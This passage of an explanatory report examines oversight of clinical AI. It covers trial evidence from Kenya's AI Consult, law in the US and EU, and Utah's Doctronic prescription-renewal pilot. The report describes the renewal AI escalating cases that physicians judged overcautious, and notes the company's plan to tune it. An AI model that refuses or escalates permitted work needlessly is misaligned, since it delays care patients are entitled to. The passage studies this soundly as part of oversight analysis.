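|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Overall, reviewers considered only 28.4% of the responses justified. They thought the clinician was wrong not to follow the advice fully in about 70% of the alerts, and wrong to follow it in only 15 cases. By this measure, failing to follow good advice fully was a much bigger problem at Penda than accepting bad advice, the reverse of what the experiments with planted errors would lead us to expect.

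The reviewers may have been too strict because they were not present at the consultations. A patient might have refused a test or been unable to pay for it without the clinician recording it. In Kano, physicians who had examined the patients had a much lower opinion of the AI's advice than physicians who read the notes. Appropriate advice, such as a reminder to record a missing detail, may also change nothing for the patient.

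Low adherence would help to explain why good advice had so little measurable effect on patients. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model would probably give better advice. But if reviewers were satisfied with more than nine alerts in ten, getting clinicians to act on alerts may bring more benefit than improving the alerts. The reviewers did not assess errors for which AI Consult raised no alert, so their findings can't settle this question.

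### What the trial can say about harm

The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths). Independent reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the results are compatible with AI Consult cutting the odds of death or admission by 70% or nearly doubling them.

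Agweyu and colleagues call the AI safe in their abstract, but in the discussion they warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. To show equal safety, they would have needed to set a non-inferiority margin for harm in advance, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers, and to enrol enough patients to test it.

Two outside academics calculated that such a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better with little or no treatment. Even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may therefore change few outcomes.

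The trial was more independent than Penda's earlier study. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Other trials that randomise a check

Trials in other fields show a similar gap between finding disease and helping patients. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) reviewed ten studies published up to the end of 2025, six of them randomised, in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*. In one trial, an AI checked patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Clinicians who had the AI diagnosed this in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for clinicians without it.

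Another trial tested a program that searches medical records for signs of dementia. Used alone, it did not increase new diagnoses (10.3%, against 12.4% with usual care). When clinics combined it with a questionnaire for patients, the rate rose to 15.4%. The questionnaire may have supplied information missing from the records. Only two of the ten studies measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither found a benefit.

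Trials of AI in colonoscopy are more like those in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

Other prospective screening studies also lend some support to MASAI's results. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD found that an AI could replace one of two radiologists without reducing detection by more than the margin the study allowed. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. The review pools the results of these studies and MASAI but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

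Emergency departments may be a practical setting for these trials, since errors there are fairly common and are often discovered within days. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes a hospital that switched its AI on and off on alternate days. The next day, doctors had to revise 5.7% of the diagnoses made with the AI on and 8.6% of those made with it off. The revision changed the child's treatment in 1 of 262 cases with AI and 8 of 405 without. Both differences could be due to chance. Days when the AI broke down also counted as days without it, which weakens the comparison.

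A larger British trial will switch a fracture AI on and off by month at hospitals in four NHS trusts, with each site's starting point chosen at random. Its protocol, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, sets the main outcome as inappropriate healthcare contacts, such as a needless referral to a fracture clinic. This is a sensible choice because it covers the consequences of both false alarms and missed fractures, and such contacts should be frequent enough to measure.

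Researchers can also enrol patients who are hard to diagnose. A safety net has more errors to catch among them than among patients with colds, so a trial can be smaller. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* reports on a Swiss trial of a computer program that suggests diagnoses. Emergency departments enrolled adults with fever, fainting, abdominal pain or vague symptoms such as general weakness, and the researchers followed them for 14 days to see whether the diagnosis changed.

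### Why screening and primary care gave different answers

Part of the difference is due to the task. Screening involves one question that a biopsy can settle, while most of what AI Consult comments on has no definitive test. A false alarm in screening also leads to more tests before anyone treats the woman, whereas if a clinical officer accepts bad advice about a drug, the patient may take the drug the same day.

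The AI also had more influence in Sweden than in Kenya. In Sweden, its score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so they could not overlook it, and they were instructed to recall the riskiest cases. In Kenya, the AI could only advise, and clinicians usually followed part of its advice.

But the results closest to patients are more alike than the headlines suggest:

| | Outcome | Ratio with AI | 95% confidence interval |
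|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Interval cancer | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 |
| AI Consult | Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

Both estimates favour AI, but both intervals are consistent with no effect. MASAI counts as a success and the Kenyan trial as a null result because MASAI was designed to show that AI was not much worse than double reading, while the Kenyan trial was designed to detect a large improvement. The Kenyan trial's upper limit of 1.08 would have met MASAI's margin of 1.20, though nobody can fairly choose a margin after seeing the results.

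Meeting that margin would also have meant less in Kenya than in Sweden, where radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do and results were no worse. AI Consult saved clinicians no time, so it is only worth having if it improves care, and a trial of about 9,000 patients was too small to show whether it does.

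## Oversight after launch in law, hospitals and Utah's prescription pilot

Even a large trial tests one version of an AI for a limited time. Once the AI is in routine use, its developer may replace the underlying model, or the hospital may start treating different patients. A safety net that used to remove more errors than it added could then do the opposite without anyone noticing. US and European law require some oversight of clinical AI, but much of the daily checking falls to hospitals and developers. Utah has published unusually detailed documents about an AI that renews prescriptions.

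### When US law treats software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the developer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from this rule. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory test or monitoring device.
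- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

An AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it needs the FDA's permission. A tool like AI Consult, which comments on written notes and gives a reason for each alert, might qualify for the exemption if a US clinic used it.

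The fourth condition relies on the clinician to catch the software's errors. If physicians can see why the software recommends a drug, they can reject bad advice, and the FDA has less need to check the software first. But the condition requires only that the software make this review possible. Clinicians may not read the reasoning, and in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reading it did not make radiologists any less likely to agree with wrong diagnoses.

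The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about the overseer. It classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can interpret and override the output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As passed, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could formally comply even if its reviewer rarely notices mistakes.

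### How a hospital can detect a fall in accuracy

Many hospitals don't check AI's accuracy on their own patients' data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that, of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% reported checking accuracy on their own data and 44% reported checking for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a model that passed a check may not be accurate a year later.

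The simplest way to monitor an AI is to have clinicians review a random sample of its decisions each month and check whether they agree with it as often as usual. Suppose they normally agree with 90% of its recommendations and review 50 cases a month. The monthly figure will vary by chance, so the hospital might investigate only when clinicians agree with 40 or fewer of the 50 recommendations. That would cause a false alarm about once in 40 months.

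If the true rate of agreement fell to 85%, this rule would trigger an investigation in only about one month in five. With 500 cases a month, an equally strict rule would trigger one in about nine months out of ten. A hospital that reviews small samples can therefore miss a moderate decline for months, although it would soon notice a severe one.

Agreement is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy. It can stay high while accuracy falls if reviewers accept wrong advice, and it can fall because the clinic has started seeing harder cases. A biopsy or later follow-up is a better check on accuracy, but it may take months or years. In the meantime, the hospital can watch for changes it can detect without a confirmed diagnosis, such as a jump in the share of patients the AI flags, which revealed problems in two of the silent trials.

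### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, signed a contract with the state in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the launch of the prescription renewal pilot in January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

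Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosis. The patient already has a diagnosis and a drug that a clinician chose, and the AI cannot change the dose or start a new treatment. But it still has to detect when the drug is no longer suitable, for example because the patient has become pregnant or developed kidney disease.

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software compares the label with Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions. If that record shows a newer dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new illnesses, or takes other medicines. If guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.

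The AI has to escalate a case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing a problem. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

About 190 drugs were eligible at the start, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, steroids and blood thinners. Controlled substances, whose sale is legally restricted because of the risk of abuse, were excluded. Under the original schedule, as at Legion Health, physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample, in this case 5% to 10%.

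The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. The state therefore had to decide which results were good enough.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years.

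The state refused a day later, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It added that only 11 of the 14 board members had signed, and said the board should have made such a recommendation in a public meeting.

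The reply reasonably answered the claim that patients were in immediate danger. It answered the board's main objection less well, because the pilot aims to reach a stage where no physician sees most renewals. If each renewal needs clinical judgement, the AI must be able to supply it, and in April the state had little evidence on whether it could. The state invited the board to examine the results as they came in, and the two later set up a joint working group.

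### Renewing drugs without the medical record

The AI may not have the patient's medical record, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the AI could therefore miss information. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but the medical record might also contain a recent kidney test, a hospital discharge note or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking a common type of antidepressant.

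The office considered refusing renewals unless Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video or telephone appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both options and ask patients who decline for a reason, mainly to protect access to care. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and easier renewals might help them most. Pharmacists in Utah can also give an emergency refill without seeing a medical record.

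The office concedes that this comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and talks to them in person, and an emergency refill is a stopgap. Missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

The office also played down the need for records, arguing less convincingly that the list already excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list included metformin, a diabetes drug, and the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to prescribing it. The office also proposed new laboratory checks for several drugs that remained eligible. Patients on certain blood thinners would need current results on file, and those taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

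The proposed rules for blood thinners include a more specific safeguard. Before each refill, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the case would go to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. These questions can reveal a danger that a general question about side effects might miss, but only if the patient recognises and reports the symptom.

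### What five months of physician review found

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

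| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated the case | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |

Physicians considered the 8.7 escalations in the last row overcautious. The 6.5 renewals above them matter more for safety. In these cases the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, and without a prior review the patient would have received the drug anyway.

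Physicians therefore thought that about 26 of every 100 requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the AI escalated 19 of them, or 75%. That 75% is the AI's sensitivity for cases that need a physician, if the first reviewer's opinion is the reference standard.

A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and often agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97% of the recommended renewals were accepted by at least one of the two physicians. If we count only the other 3% as the AI's mistakes, its sensitivity rises to about 90%.

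The 91% figure is probably too generous. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician reviewed renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the AI's score. Some renewals that the first physician accepted might have failed a second review. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison makes the 91% look better, since two physicians would not agree on every case either.

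The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not know anything was missing. The results include no patient outcomes, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation.

An audit would give stronger evidence if physicians made their decisions before seeing the AI's recommendation. Someone would also need to interview a sample of patients separately to find out what the AI had failed to ask.

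### From 250 renewals to 250 in each group

The original schedule was flawed because the AI could begin renewing a drug without prior approval before physicians had reviewed any requests for it. About 190 drugs were eligible, so if each of the 250 patients renewed one, physicians would review an average of fewer than two requests per drug. They might see many requests for common blood pressure tablets and none for a rarer, riskier drug.

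The state later changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The original drug list has at least nine classes, such as mental health and cardiovascular drugs. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups reach the second phase. The state also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from the list.

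This is a substantial improvement, but 250 prescriptions is still a small number for detecting rare harms. If physicians found no serious error in 250 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A common drug can also account for most of the prescriptions in its group. And the rule now counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who renews three medicines in the same group could count three times.

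Doctronic was still in the first phase in mid-2026. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and the office stated that any continuation would need a decision. For the second phase, the agreement requires physicians to retrospectively review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. A full review would find about ten times as many individual errors as the sample.

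### Incident reports

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified it of a serious safety incident. When physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor or, at most, moderate. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

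If the software renewed a drug it was supposed to block, a single incident report would be enough to reveal the fault. The report could also show which safety layer failed and whether a pharmacist or physician had a chance to stop the error.

As at Penda, the number of reports does not show how often harm occurs. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes from renewals, but only those it becomes aware of. It might never hear, for example, about a patient on a renewed blood thinner who goes to an emergency department with internal bleeding. The staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug, and even if they do, they may reasonably regard the bleeding as a known risk of the medicine.

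Physicians had to approve every renewal in the first three months, which also helps explain the absence of serious reports. A better test of later phases would be to contact a random sample of patients, or to compare their hospital admissions with those of similar patients who renewed the same drugs through a clinic.

Utah has stricter reporting rules for its newer pilots in which an AI can start treatment. Companies must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then loses its autonomy and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This is sensible because the state can restore physician review without first proving that the AI caused the harm.

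### Changes to the model

Updating a model can make earlier monitoring results out of date. The new version may be more accurate overall but worse at recognising when to escalate. Afrasyab also found that the same safety instruction can affect two models very differently.

Under US law, the developer of an AI that counts as a medical device can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the developer will test each one. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. Other changes generally need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

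Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its AI to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of the AI's escalations overcautious. The change would save patients time, but it would need careful testing because it could also lead the AI to approve some of the cases it now correctly escalates. Utah has said that it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

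The agreement does not specify whether physicians must start a new count of 250 after such a change. They probably should, at least for drugs that the change affects. Before releasing an update, Doctronic could also run the old and new versions on the same past requests and have physicians examine every case where the answers differ. Most answers would probably stay the same, so this would take much less time than reviewing them all, but it would miss errors that both versions make.

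The measures Doctronic reports include the share of renewals the AI approves and the time each takes. Both would look better if the AI escalated fewer cases, although the office states that its agreements give companies nothing to gain from escalating less. The state would have to read those figures alongside the share of approvals that physicians reject.

### Utah pilots that include diagnosis

Utah's other renewal pilots are also narrow. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion Health's AI does not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and that it escalates cases where a patient reports pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

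Some pilots now go beyond renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in March that the state had approved Dentacor, a tool that helps make dental diagnoses from X-rays. In September, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which an AI can diagnose mild or moderate acne and issue the first prescription. The AI uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions, and chooses from a fixed list of topical treatments. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Expect Fitness has approval for an AI that assesses women and plans pelvic floor exercises, but its pilot had not begun by early October.

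Published accounts of Nolla's oversight do not match:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | State's general description of such pilots |
|---|---|---|
| First | One physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| Second | Physicians review prescriptions daily after issue, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after issue |
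| Third | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly |

Two reviewers would be a stronger safeguard than one, as long as neither saw the other's answer. But if both judge the same photograph, they may, like the AI, mistake a similar-looking condition for acne.

The state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases before an AI can leave the first stage. The number of cases matters because, with only 100 patients, an AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would still reach 95% about 18% of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, just above the threshold.

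Utah can suspend its own rules for the pilot, but not the FDA's. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed permission before launch. The system could not easily use the exemption for decision support, because it analyses images and, after the first stage, prescribes without a professional first reviewing its recommendation. Doctronic's AI would have a similar difficulty once physicians stopped approving renewals beforehand. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, so the state's review may be the main outside check on these systems for now.

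### Who is responsible for an error

In every Utah prescribing pilot, a licensed physician is the official prescriber, even when the AI acts alone. The state argues that this makes a person accountable for each prescription. Companies must also have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims, and patients keep their right to sue.

The physician's responsibility stays the same even as their chance to prevent an error shrinks. In the first phase, the named physician can stop a bad renewal. If reviewers later check 5% to 10% of renewals, at least nine in ten will carry the name of a physician who may never have seen them. Holding that physician liable would not prevent many errors, because physicians can't correct renewals they never see.

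It could also weaken the company's incentive to improve the AI. Doctronic decides how cautious the system is and which questions it asks, so it can prevent errors that a reviewer cannot. A physician who fears being blamed might reject good recommendations as well as bad ones, or might refuse the work. But a physician who approves a renewal despite an obvious danger has made a separate mistake, and always blaming the company would give physicians less reason to review carefully.

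Utah's documents only partly resolve this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the licensing standards for clinicians are unchanged. But under the agreement, the state will not enforce certain professional conduct rules against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. That protects the physician from state discipline, but not from a patient's lawsuit.

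Doctronic added to the confusion by declaring in its terms of service that it could not be held liable for malpractice and by capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state later listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot.

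Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided who pays when an AI makes this kind of mistake. In her commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she criticises the contract for being unclear about Doctronic's accountability. She considers most of the eligible drugs low-risk, but warns of scope creep, in which approval for a modest use leads to much broader use with less scrutiny.

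By the time the state presented to the medical board, it had about 40 new proposals to assess. It was also considering longer-term ways to regulate clinical AI, including a licence modelled on a physician's. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, and the state would then monitor the AI through a "digital residency", a supervised period like the one new doctors complete before practising alone.
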